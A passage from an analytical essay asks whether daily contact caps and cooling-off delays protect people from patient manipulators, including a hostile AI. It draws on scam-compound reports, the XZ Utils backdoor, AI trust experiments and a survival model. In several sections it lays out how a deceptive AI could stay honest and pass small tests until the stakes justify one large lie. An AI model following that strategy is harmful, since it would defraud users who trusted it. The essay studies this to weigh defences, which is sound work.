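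Four days is well below almost every duration in the table, but it was only the time he was given to win a target's affection, and payment could come later. It was also an order, which he may not have been able to carry out. *Two victims on opposite sides of the global scam industry* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that his captors beat him for being bad at scamming people. One man's orders can't establish how common such quotas are, but they do show that at least one syndicate preferred to try a great many people quickly rather than a few slowly. A compulsory wait of a week or two would be a serious obstacle to that kind of fraudster.

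A well-known series from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, measures how long a scam as a whole stays active, not how long the scammer spends on each victim. CyberScoop reports that scams that began in 2020 stayed active for 271 days on average, and those that began in 2024 for 42. The drop does not necessarily mean that cons are getting faster, because a syndicate can talk to someone for six months and open a new wallet for the last few weeks. The 2024 figure also covers only part of the year, and a scam that began that spring could not yet have lasted 271 days.

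Chainalysis's own explanation makes the figures even less useful as evidence of scammers' impatience. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company attributed the fall partly to a shift from broad Ponzi schemes (which pay early investors with later investors' money) to targeted frauds such as pig butchering, one of the slowest ways to defraud an individual. It also cited stricter enforcement and the blacklisting of scam addresses. SC Media's *Online scam durations significantly shorten* adds that Chainalysis's research lead, Eric Jardine, pointed to better tracing of scammers' infrastructure, which gives them a reason to replace it often, something they can do without hurrying the victim.

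### What waiting costs a human fraudster

Labor costs explain much of why scammers hurry. A worker who can keep up 100 conversations at once gets through 750 people a month at four days each, but only 33 at three months each. The slow con therefore has to bring in more than twenty times as much per person to earn the same amount. It sometimes does, since a victim with retirement savings can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars. WTOP News describes a divorced man in his sixties who lost $400,000 to a woman he knew as "Eliza".

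The workers have even less reason to be patient than the syndicates do. PCIJ (2025) describes a team of ten whose managers ordered them to bring in at least ₱20 million a month, roughly a third of a million dollars. The target was impossible, and the managers punished the team for missing it. A worker who expects a beating at the end of the month will not want to spend eleven months on one victim, even if the syndicate would earn more that way.

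Raids add to the pressure. Myanmar's military raided and then bombed the KK Park compound in late 2025 (Kinetz, 2025), and a rebel group stormed another compound, Shunda Park, on November 21, according to PBS. The following April, an American operation targeted three compounds named Tai Chang, which was also the name of the compound where Koorimannil had worked (The Washington Times, 2026). In May, a US strike force and several technology companies disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts in four days, according to Altoona Mirror's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026).

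Few of the fraudsters go to prison. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators, and ABC News reports that at least 25 new compounds have gone up in Myanmar since the crackdown. A raid does its damage mainly by cutting off conversations with victims who have not yet paid, so the longer each con takes, the more unfinished cons a syndicate can lose.

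Automation would remove most of these costs. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that human scammers may soon be unnecessary because AI agents can work around the clock. Gressel and colleagues' insiders thought this was premature because trafficked labor was still cheaper than access to language models. But that access has been getting cheaper, and the researchers expect full automation eventually.

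Cheaper conversation won't necessarily lead fraudsters to run longer cons, though. So far the syndicates appear to use AI mainly to reach more people at once. Chainalysis, as reported by PYMNTS, found that AI-enabled scams were 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones, and attributes this to the tools letting scammers handle more victims and persuade them better. In Gressel and colleagues' seven-day experiment, an AI won trust faster than a person did, so an AI might also finish a con sooner. The records of romance-baiting show that long cons can be profitable even when fraudsters have to pay wages and contend with raids, but they do not yet show anyone becoming more patient because those burdens have gone.

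### Two years of useful work

The XZ Utils case, from software, is an example of a con without a monthly quota. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that most versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small improvements of good quality.

The next spring, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere began complaining on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow, and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the project's releases. Many people who have studied the case suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan,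 but nobody has publicly established who was behind any of them.

In February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. It would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on many of the machines that installed it. Pressure to move quickly then resumed, with Jia Tan and others urging Linux distributors to adopt the new version. Five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published a warning on March 29.

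This attacker was far more patient than any romance scammer in the table except the one in the on-and-off three-year case. No cooling-off delay of ordinary length would have changed Collin's mind about a colleague who had been helping him for months. Pressure still appeared twice, first when the attacker needed Collin to share control and then when the attacker needed the distributors to ship the code.

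A delay did limit the damage at the second of these points. The major Linux distributions try out new software in test versions before adding it to the stable versions that most servers run, and the backdoor had reached few systems beyond those running test versions when Freund found it. The weeks in testing helped because people whom Jia Tan had neither chosen nor befriended were using the code. But none of them was looking for a backdoor, and Freund might not have investigated if the logins had been half a second faster.

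## Compare the limits with the contact an AI needs to win trust

Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for 28 months, but nobody knows how many hours Lasse Collin spent corresponding with him. Records of romance-baiting scams also give the length of contact in weeks and months, whereas exposure limits are set in minutes. Whether a limit of half an hour a day could have protected the surveyor depends on how much conversation it takes before someone trusts an AI enough to do what it asks. Several research teams have published experiments in which people talked to an AI repeatedly over days or weeks. None lasted three months or involved asking people for their savings. But most sessions were well under half an hour, so the results are direct evidence on whether trust can form within the limits.

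### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment alongside their interviews with insiders. The participants thought they had joined a study of how people form relationships online. Each texted with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, as agreed. One stranger was a person the researchers had trained for six hours. The other was an AI, which the participants did not know. Both followed a seven-day agenda that the researchers drew from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. They gave emotional support and stayed in regular touch, but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform of a real scam.

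Twenty-two people finished the week and filled in questionnaires about both partners. They scored the AI higher on overall trust (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such studies if people trusted both partners equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for how connected they felt (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online relationships, but those gaps could easily be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

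Of the 22 participants, 46% (about ten) installed the app the AI recommended and 18% (about four) installed the one the human recommended. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value, and whether it is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact McNemar test (a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers) gives p = 0.03 if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and p = 0.18 if none of them did. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may simply have had more use for a productivity app.

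Participants divided their time unevenly, which is the most important detail for anyone setting a limit. The 15 minutes were a minimum that people often exceeded, and they sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than the human. One participant said of the AI's company that "it was almost addictive". The AI may have won more trust because it was better company or because it got more contact, and the experiment can't separate the two. If contact made the difference, a strict cap of 15 minutes would have removed some of the AI's lead. The researchers asked how much people trusted each partner only at the end of the week, so the trust could have formed on the first evening or built up over all seven days.

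Some features of the study probably understate the danger. Most participants had a university degree and came from a university community, so scammers would find them harder to fool than their usual targets. Other features exaggerate it. The human partners lacked a scammer's months of practice and fear of punishment, which makes the AI look better by comparison. Participants had also agreed to reply every day, whereas someone who gets a message from a stranger can ignore it. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest, which left the more willing ones. Above all, installing a free app requires almost nothing from a participant, and Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% does not predict how many people would lose money.

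So the experiment shows that an AI can get a small favor from a fair share of willing people within a week. The experiment required each person to spend 105 minutes with the AI, though most probably spent more. Under his half-hour limit, the surveyor reached 105 minutes on the fourth day.

### Ten minutes a day for a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial with shorter sessions in the United Kingdom, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The participants knew it was an AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either their personal wellbeing or British policy, and randomly gave some of them an AI that remembered their earlier sessions.

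The researchers also varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. The five settings ranged from cold and formal at the lowest to very warm and personal at the highest. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered a follow-up survey a month later.

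Several signs of attachment grew with repeated conversations. Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The average rating rose by about 2 points a week, with most of the rise in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation. Compared with a month with a cold AI, a month with a relationship-seeking one made people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future and about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on either.

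Many other measures stayed flat or fell. People found the AI about as helpful in the fourth week as in the first. How much they saw it as a friend or a tool had settled by the end of the first week. They initially found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Their feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Giving the AI a memory made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising because slow manipulation depends so much on memory.

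People can become more attached to an AI while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants this way. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking AI, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold AI. A patient attacker could exploit this, because a person who would miss the conversations has a reason to keep the attacker happy.

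However, the trial measured attachment, not whether anyone would do what the AI asked. Its closest measure was a rating of reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice that week. A relationship-seeking AI raised this rating by less than 3 points. The topic mattered more. In the first week, people who talked about personal matters rated their reliance 7 points higher than those who talked about policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. That is worrying for someone like the surveyor, whose conversations are nearly all personal, though a 10-point gap in a self-rating is far less serious than handing over savings.

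The comparison with the single conversation is also the best evidence for exposure limits. People who talked to the AI once showed fewer signs of attachment a month later than people who talked to it twenty times. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, but they recruited both from the same pool, and the difference is in the expected direction. However, the comparison concerns the number of conversations, and nobody in the trial had half an hour a day, so the trial can't show whether ten minutes a day is safer than thirty.

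The "dose" in this trial's title is the strength of the steering vector, not the minutes of contact. Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the second-highest setting, and the highest one put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unsteered setting to that peak. An attacker would therefore not need an unusually affectionate AI, which might even arouse suspicion. A rule that limited warmth would have to push it well below the level of ordinary chatbots.

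### More sessions, and mixed results

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern of small gains over sessions of 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The 992 participants were asked to seek advice from a chatbot about their relationships with other people. With each session, they felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation per session, and willingness to take advice rose by less than a tenth. These gains might have continued over a longer period or leveled off after a week.

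Personalizing a chatbot did not make users trust it faster. Some participants had a chatbot that could draw on their earlier sessions, and others had one that drew on a long questionnaire about their lives. Neither produced more closeness than a chatbot with no information about them. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized versions. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so the researchers suspect that the different instructions they gave it may explain this. Personalization also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test at the end. A deceiver who has studied the victim may thus gain less from it than the scammers' careful note-taking would suggest, at least in the first week.

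The findings about asking other people for advice may matter more for long cons. Akbulut and colleagues report that after the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, people had become less comfortable asking humans than they were before the study. A victim has to be willing to ask someone else to get an independent check, so a week of pleasant advice could weaken this protection even if the AI never tells anyone to keep a secret. But every group talked to a chatbot for the same five days, and without a group that had less contact, it is hard to say how much of this came from the chatbot and how much from getting used to the study.

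Weekly contact is harder to judge. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which 770 Italian adults each had one ten-turn conversation a week with an AI for four weeks and filled in a questionnaire about their trust in language models before every session. The paper does not report whether trust or opinions changed over that time, so it is not evidence for or against exposure limits. The data are public, and someone could easily look for a trend. Any result would apply more to argument than to friendship, though, because the researchers' instructions to the AI included pointing out fallacies in what the participants wrote.

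Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, also studied one conversation a week, but with people who already used the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. Participants talked to a plain chatbot the researchers had built, and from the third week on, their views of it grew more similar to their views of their own companions. Of the 110 people who began, 84 remained in the fourth week, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who never came to like it. The result is probably better evidence of how quickly people used to AI company will accept a new companion than of how a newcomer comes to trust an AI. For people used to AI company, even a limit of one conversation a week may be too loose.

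### When people trust the AI from the start

A trust-building phase makes sense only if people begin with little trust. In one series of experiments, they began with a lot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave university students questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Each conversation could last up to five minutes, but in the first experiment the average was 1.2 minutes, so all five took about six minutes.

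In that experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, and the one that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%. Students had been unsure of their answers to this last question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway. Trust in the bad adviser did fall. When it disagreed with a student, it prevailed 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

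The second experiment was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The adviser persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong, and repeated contact did not change how often students followed it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people began with high trust in the AI and lost it only when they had evidence of mistakes. The adviser was slightly less successful in longer conversations, perhaps because doubtful students argued for longer.

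In a third experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the student had answered correctly and was about 95% sure of. The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer after talking to the adviser.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students could check its answers | Students could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
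| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The always-right adviser gave four honest answers and then a false one, something like a small-scale long con. Checking protected students well against an adviser that had been wrong all along, but it seems to have helped the always-right adviser, since students who could confirm its first four answers gave way more often than those who couldn't. Fake trading platforms reassure victims in much the same way by letting them withdraw a small sum. The usual advice to test a new contact with something small could therefore backfire when a deceiver is willing to pass the test.

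People can also side with an AI against experts after a single conversation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 407 participants learned about a fictional city that needed flood barriers, and about a budget that experts recommended. Most of those who had approved the budget rejected it after an AI argued against it. The AI was most persuasive when it used a neutral tone and did not refer to the person's background. Warmth may therefore help an AI keep someone talking to it over a month without helping it win a particular argument.

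The participants in these experiments had little to lose by believing the AI. An AI may need hardly any time to win enough trust for small requests, and if so, no daily cap that people would tolerate could prevent it. Nobody has measured how much contact it takes before people will risk something as important as the surveyor's savings, but the long bonds in Oak and Shafiq's interviews suggest that it often takes months. Exposure limits are therefore more likely to help prevent such losses than the student experiments imply.

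### What existing limits require

Few of the time rules for AI companions end a conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to send a reminder to users they know are minors at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law does not require break reminders for adults.

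New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers users of every age but does not mention breaks. The operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required a pop-up reminder to pause after more than two hours of continuous use.

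Developers have added reminders of their own. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, without specifying how many minutes counted as long. Character.AI had earlier announced a notice for users who had been in a session for an hour. It later went beyond reminders and set full exposure limits for users under 18. It capped their open-ended chats with its characters, at first at two hours a day, and ended those chats weeks later, in November 2025.

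The table compares these limits with the contact in the studies. It leaves out OpenAI's reminders and the two studies of weekly conversations because there are no minutes to compare for them.

| Minutes | Study or limit | What happened, or what the limit does |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 in one sitting | Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Most students adopted the AI's answer to the last question |
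| 5–10 each weekday, four weeks | Kirk and colleagues | Several signs of attachment grew |
| At least 15 a day, seven days | Gressel and colleagues | 46% installed an app for the AI |
| 15–20 a day, five days | Akbulut and colleagues | Closeness and willingness to take advice rose |
| 30 a day | The surveyor's limit | Ends contact for the day |
| 60 in one session | Character.AI's notice | Tells users how long they have been on |
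| 120 a day | Character.AI's temporary cap, 2025 | Ended chats for the day for users under 18 |
| 120 without a break | China's draft rules | Reminder to pause |
| 180 without a break | California, known minors | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| 180 without a break | New York, all users | Notice that the user is not talking to a human |

The earliest reminder comes after an hour, three times the longest daily session any of these studies asked for. Participants in the UK trial talked to the AI for 100 to 200 minutes in the whole month, spread over twenty conversations. A teenager in California could hold all twenty back to back and get the first reminder near the end, or not at all.

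The laws may still do what legislators intended. Legislators were responding to teenagers who spent whole evenings with a chatbot, users in a suicidal crisis, and people who might mistake software for a person. A reminder after two or three hours makes some sense for a very long session, but a long con can succeed with fifteen minutes of conversation every evening.

Showing the reminders earlier would probably not change much either, because a user can dismiss them and carry on. New York's notice would help people like the participants in the seven-day experiment, who did not know that one of their partners was an AI. But a criminal who passes an AI off as a person will not send the notice. And the people in the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI and grew attached to it anyway.

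### How low a cap would have to go

A cap would have to allow less than five minutes a day to stay below every daily dose in the repeated-contact studies. Even that would not be low enough to rule out the contact in the first row of the table, where five conversations averaging little more than a minute each changed people's answers.

Five minutes is only the lowest amount that researchers chose to test. Three minutes might build trust just as well, or the participants who talked for ten might account for most of the attachment in the UK trial. A half-hour cap could also be useful, even though it is longer than the times studied, if people trust an AI more after thirty minutes a day than after fifteen. No study has randomly assigned people to different numbers of minutes, so the case for a half-hour cap is weak mainly because it is untested. Some trust forms well below that cap, but we don't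 know how much more would form above it.

Total conversation time also keeps growing under any daily cap. At five minutes a day, the surveyor and his contact would have talked for seven and a half hours in three months instead of 45, which is still more than twice what anyone had in the UK trial. Limiting the number of days might work better than limiting minutes, because people in that trial who had one conversation showed much less attachment than people who had twenty. But to match the single conversation, the limit would have to be about one day a month.

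Since 2021, China has allowed minors to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which comes to three hours in a normal week. Even a cap this strict, if applied to AI, would allow more time per week than any of the daily studies required people to spend with the AI.

A cap of less than five minutes a day would make AI useless for most ordinary purposes. Political conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so the cap would have cut off the average conversation. In surveys cited by Akbulut and colleagues, about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults say they use AI every day. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT each week, mostly for information and practical guidance, and that about 30% of their messages concern paid work. A bookkeeper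 who wanted help finding an error in a spreadsheet would run out of time while still explaining the columns.

If lawmakers capped only companion apps, they would spare the bookkeeper but miss many people who use AI for companionship or emotional support. A third of the adults in the UK trial had used AI this way in the previous year, and most of those had turned to a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT. Extending the cap to general-purpose systems would also limit the bookkeeper's spreadsheet work. A cap on companion apps would also miss the assistant in Beth Barnes's essay, which earns trust by being right about everyday matters and would not look like a companion.

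Limiting warmth would burden users much less than limiting minutes. In the UK trial, people rated the cold AI as just as helpful as the warm one, came to like it more over the weeks, and were less attached to it. But limiting warmth has two weaknesses as a protection against manipulation. The neutral AI was the most persuasive one in the flood-barrier experiment, so an AI can persuade people without charm. The guardian would also need to control how the AI behaves, and the surveyor's daughter cannot do that with a stranger on her father's phone.

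She could limit that one contact and leave the rest of his conversations alone. A cap of five minutes a day would then inconvenience him very little, since he could still ask another assistant about his boiler for as long as he liked. But she would have to know which contact to limit, and after three months without a request, this one may well have been the last she would have picked.

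## Calculate what a limit costs an attacker who can wait

Because of the daughter's half-hour rule, the contact took three months to win her father's trust. How well the rule protected him depends on how much those months burdened the contact. A simple model can illustrate this, though its formulas and most of its numbers are assumptions rather than findings about real cons.

Suppose a manipulator needs *H* hours of contact before someone will do what it asks. An exposure limit allows *c* hours a day, and a cooling-off delay adds *D* days at the end. The con then takes *T* days:

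*T* = *H*/*c* + *D*

Let *V* be what the manipulator would gain if it could succeed at once. Waiting makes the con worth less for two reasons. One is the detection hazard, *h*, which may end the con on any day. The prize also loses value at a daily rate *r*, the attacker's impatience, which covers every other reason for hurrying, such as a monthly quota or the risk of a police raid. If both rates stay constant, the con's expected value at the start is:

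*V* × exp(−(*r* + *h*)*T*)

Here exp(−*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*x*. If the attacker is not at all impatient, *r* is zero and exp(−*hT*) is the probability that the con lasts to the end.

### Fifty hours or two

No one has measured *H* for a long con, but Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, has estimated it for friendship. The university's *How to make friends?* (2018) describes his two studies. In one, he asked 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months about someone they had met since and how many hours they had spent together. In the other, he asked 112 first-year students about two new acquaintances, then followed up four and seven weeks later. He estimated that people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends, though hours spent working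 together counted for less.

At half an hour a day, 50 hours takes 100 days, slightly longer than the surveyor's contact needed. If the detection hazard is 0.5% a day, the attacker has a 61% chance of going undetected for those 100 days. At 5% a day, the chance is under 1%. At the lower hazard, adding a three-day delay reduces the attacker's chances by about 1.5%, which would deter almost no one.

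Hall's hours are a rough stand-in for the time an attacker needs to gain someone's trust. People spend more time with those they already like, so friendship may cause some of the hours rather than result from them. He also studied people who mostly met in person, and people can like a casual friend without trusting him with their savings. An attacker who needed the 200 hours of a close friendship would take 400 days under the same cap and survive a 0.5% daily hazard only 14% of the time.

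The experiments with AI suggest that an attacker needs far less contact time to get small favors. In the seven-day study by Gressel and colleagues, nearly half of the participants installed an app for an AI after a required minimum of 105 minutes of contact. If two hours is enough and the cap is 15 minutes a day, the con takes 8 days and survives even the 5% hazard 67% of the time. The table gives more combinations and leaves out any cooling-off delay.

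| Contact needed | Daily cap | Days needed | Survives at 0.5% a day | Survives at 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 2 hours | 25 | 88% | 29% |
| 50 hours | 30 minutes | 100 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 50 hours | 5 minutes | 600 | 5% | practically never |
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | 8 | 96% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 | 89% | 30% |

A cap therefore protects people much better against large requests than against small ones, if large requests need more contact. For small requests, an attacker limited to five minutes a day still has good odds unless the chance of detection is well above 5% a day.

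### What makes a day expensive

Without a delay, the chance of survival depends only on *hH*/*c*, so halving the cap helps exactly as much as doubling the detection hazard. In the 100-day case, either change reduces that chance from 61% to 37%. But halving the cap also halves the person's time with honest contacts, which better detection need not do. If nobody is looking for the deception and the attacker is in no hurry, *h* and *r* are both close to zero, and a longer wait hardly hurts the attacker. The extra time protects the person only if somebody is likely to discover the con during it.

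The model assumes that the chance of discovery depends on the number of days. That suits events such as a visit from the daughter, a news report about a similar scam or a platform closing the contact's account. Other discoveries depend on how much the deceiver says, because every hour of conversation is another chance to contradict an earlier story. If each hour carried a 1% chance of exposure and there were no other risks, the deceiver would have a 61% chance of getting through 50 hours undiscovered, however long a cap spread them out. A capable AI should make few such slips, so most of its risk would probably come from outside the conversation, and that risk adds up while a cap makes it wait.

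People also differ in how quickly they notice a deception. Suppose half of an attacker's targets have a daily hazard of 5% and the other half 0.5%. A guardian who put the average, 2.75%, into the formula would expect 6% of the cons to survive 100 days. In fact 31% would, because most of the cons against the less suspicious half survive. By then that half makes up 99% of the people still talking to the attacker. A three-day hold on the first day would stop nearly 8% of all the cons, but a hold on the hundredth day would stop only about 1.5% of those that remain. The scam syndicates do the same screening deliberately when they drop people who keep expressing doubts.

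Nobody knows the real hazard, but the known cases rule out some values. At a constant hazard of 5% a day, fewer than one con in ten million would survive 11 months, the length of the longest bond in Oak and Shafiq's interviews. The hazard must have been much lower for that victim. Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for about 28 months before releasing the backdoor. At a hazard of 0.5% a day, an attempt would last that long only about 1.4% of the time. Either Jia Tan was lucky, or the hazard was lower still, or similar attempts failed without anyone hearing of them.

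### When a lie starts to pay

The formula assumes that the contact makes the request at a fixed point, once there is enough trust. A real attacker can choose when to ask, and economists have studied that choice since the 1980s. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The second person can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate, valuable information or useful services. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave just like a friend for a while. Each time the enemy could lie, they compare what the lie would gain now with what their credibility could gain later. They tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to justify using up their reputation on a lie.

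A few years earlier, reputation had been a puzzle for game theory. In a game with a known last round, a deceiver has nothing to lose by cheating in that round. Everyone can foresee this, so good behavior in the round before earns no trust either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of uncertainty about the other player's payoffs is enough to change this. If the other player might be a friend, an enemy gains by imitating one in the early rounds. The surveyor faces this uncertainty because most friendly strangers are not criminals and he cannot tell what this one wants.

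Sobel's reasoning and the cost model together show how detection changes the enemy's timing. Suppose the contact could get £2,000 from the surveyor straight away, or £60,000 after 100 days of building trust. If the contact is not impatient and the hazard is 0.5% a day, the larger sum has an expected value of about £36,400, so the contact waits. At 5% a day it is worth about £400, so the contact does better to take the £2,000. The two options have equal expected value at a hazard of about 3.4% a day.

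Better detection can therefore make an attacker less patient, even if the limits on contact have the opposite effect. The surveyor might still lose £2,000, but he would keep his savings. A cooling-off delay also has some chance of stopping a hurried request.

The same comparison applies to small tests, such as lending the contact a little money. The loan would expose a deceiver who can't resist a small sum or can't wait for a larger one, but an attacker waiting for £60,000 will repay it on time.

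### Fifty good answers

How much a good record should reassure someone is a matter of probability. Suppose that before any contact, the surveyor thinks there is a 10% chance that an adviser is hostile. He asks it 50 questions whose answers he can check, and every answer is good. If a hostile adviser would have cheated visibly on 5% of the questions, it would get through all 50 with a probability of 0.95 to the power 50, or 7.7%. An honest adviser, assuming it makes no mistakes, gets through them every time. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the adviser is hostile is now:

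(0.10 × 0.077) / (0.10 × 0.077 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.8%

The record has made hostility more than ten times less likely. But if a hostile adviser imitates an honest one perfectly, it also gets through all 50 questions every time. The 0.077 becomes 1, and the probability that the adviser is hostile stays at 10%, even after a thousand good answers. If a hostile adviser would cheat on one question in a hundred, the probability after 50 good answers is 6.3%.

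If honest advisers make mistakes, a perfect record can be evidence that an adviser is hostile. For example, if honest advisers get 5% of questions wrong and a careful hostile one gets none wrong, fifty correct answers in a row would raise the probability of hostility from 10% to 59%. Nobody could rely on this in practice, because a deceiver clever enough to avoid mistakes could also make a few on purpose.

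The surveyor also knows that the contact asked for nothing for three months. Suppose half of hostile contacts are impatient and would have asked for money in the first month. Ruling them out lowers his estimate of the chance that this contact is hostile from 10% to about 5%. He is right to be somewhat reassured, but all the remaining danger comes from contacts willing to wait.

The surveyor wants to know what the contact will do when a large sum is at stake, and he has no record of that. Its answers about boilers and pensions would be evidence of this only if it had something to gain by lying about them. If a patient deceiver always tells the truth when little is at stake, the surveyor learns nothing about its motives from those answers, however many he collects.

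### Whether limits make attackers patient

Criminologists have long studied whether people who can't commit a crime one way commit it another way, which they call displacement. This research is the closest thing to a test of the claim that limits push attackers towards patience. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks and lighting to make a particular crime harder. They found displacement in 26% of 574 inspections. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell where the measures did not apply.

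The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using these counts only as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the 102 evaluations had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a later review of police operations aimed at particular places, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly concluded that displacement is far from inevitable and that diffusion of benefit is more likely.

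So when fraudsters meet a three-day hold, many will presumably look for an easier victim or give up rather than take up long cons. But much of this research concerns crimes in particular streets, and researchers look for the displaced crime in streets nearby, so they would not notice an offender who responded by spending a year befriending somebody. A burglar also needs money this week, whereas a hostile AI might want something from one particular person and have no easier target.

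Even modest displacement could undo the benefit of a limit. Suppose 100 attackers use fast pressure and succeed 20% of the time, and limits cut this to 10%. Some of them then switch to a long con that takes 100 days. If trust always forms and the detection hazard is 0.5% a day, 61% of the long cons succeed, and once about a fifth of the attackers have switched, there are more victims than before the limits. At a hazard of 5% a day, hardly any long cons succeed, so each attacker who switches reduces the expected number of victims. The 26% from the crime studies doesn't show whether a fifth of real attackers would switch, because it is the share of inspections that found some displacement, not the share of offenders who changed their methods.

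A limit would not make an attacker more patient in two cases. In the first, the attacker loses nothing by waiting, so it would choose the long con anyway if that brought in more money. The limit therefore changes the behavior only of attackers for whom hurrying used to be better. In the second, trust builds up gradually. The model assumed that the attacker gets nothing below a threshold of *H* hours, so halving the cap doubles the wait. Suppose instead that the amount someone will hand over grows in proportion to the hours of contact. The attacker then maximizes *cT* × exp(−(*r* + *h*)*T*) by asking at *T* = 1/(*r* + *h*), whatever the cap. If *r* and *h* add up to 1% a day, it asks on day 100. Cutting the cap from 30 minutes to 15 halves the amount the attacker can get but doesn't delay the request.

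Records of romance-baiting partly fit this gradual version, since victims start with small payments and go on to much larger ones. But fraudsters also spend months asking for nothing, which fits the threshold version better. Their campaigns have, if anything, become shorter in recent years, though for reasons that have little to do with how patient they are with each victim. None of this shows that limits have made fraudsters more patient, but it doesn't rule out that limits would make an AI more patient.

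### Contact spread thin

The model also assumes that an hour of contact has the same effect whether it comes in one evening or is spread over four. But research on memory shows that people generally remember things better when they learn them in sessions spread over time. If trust works similarly, a cap could make each hour more effective for the manipulator.

Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, looked for this effect in eleven field experiments on one of India's largest restaurant search websites. On each visit, the site randomly assigned users to see banner ads for a particular restaurant or none. Some users saw more than two of the ads on their second visit and came back a third time. About 2.5% of them went to the restaurant's page on the third visit if their first two visits were within a week of each other, compared with 4.4% if those visits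 were further apart.

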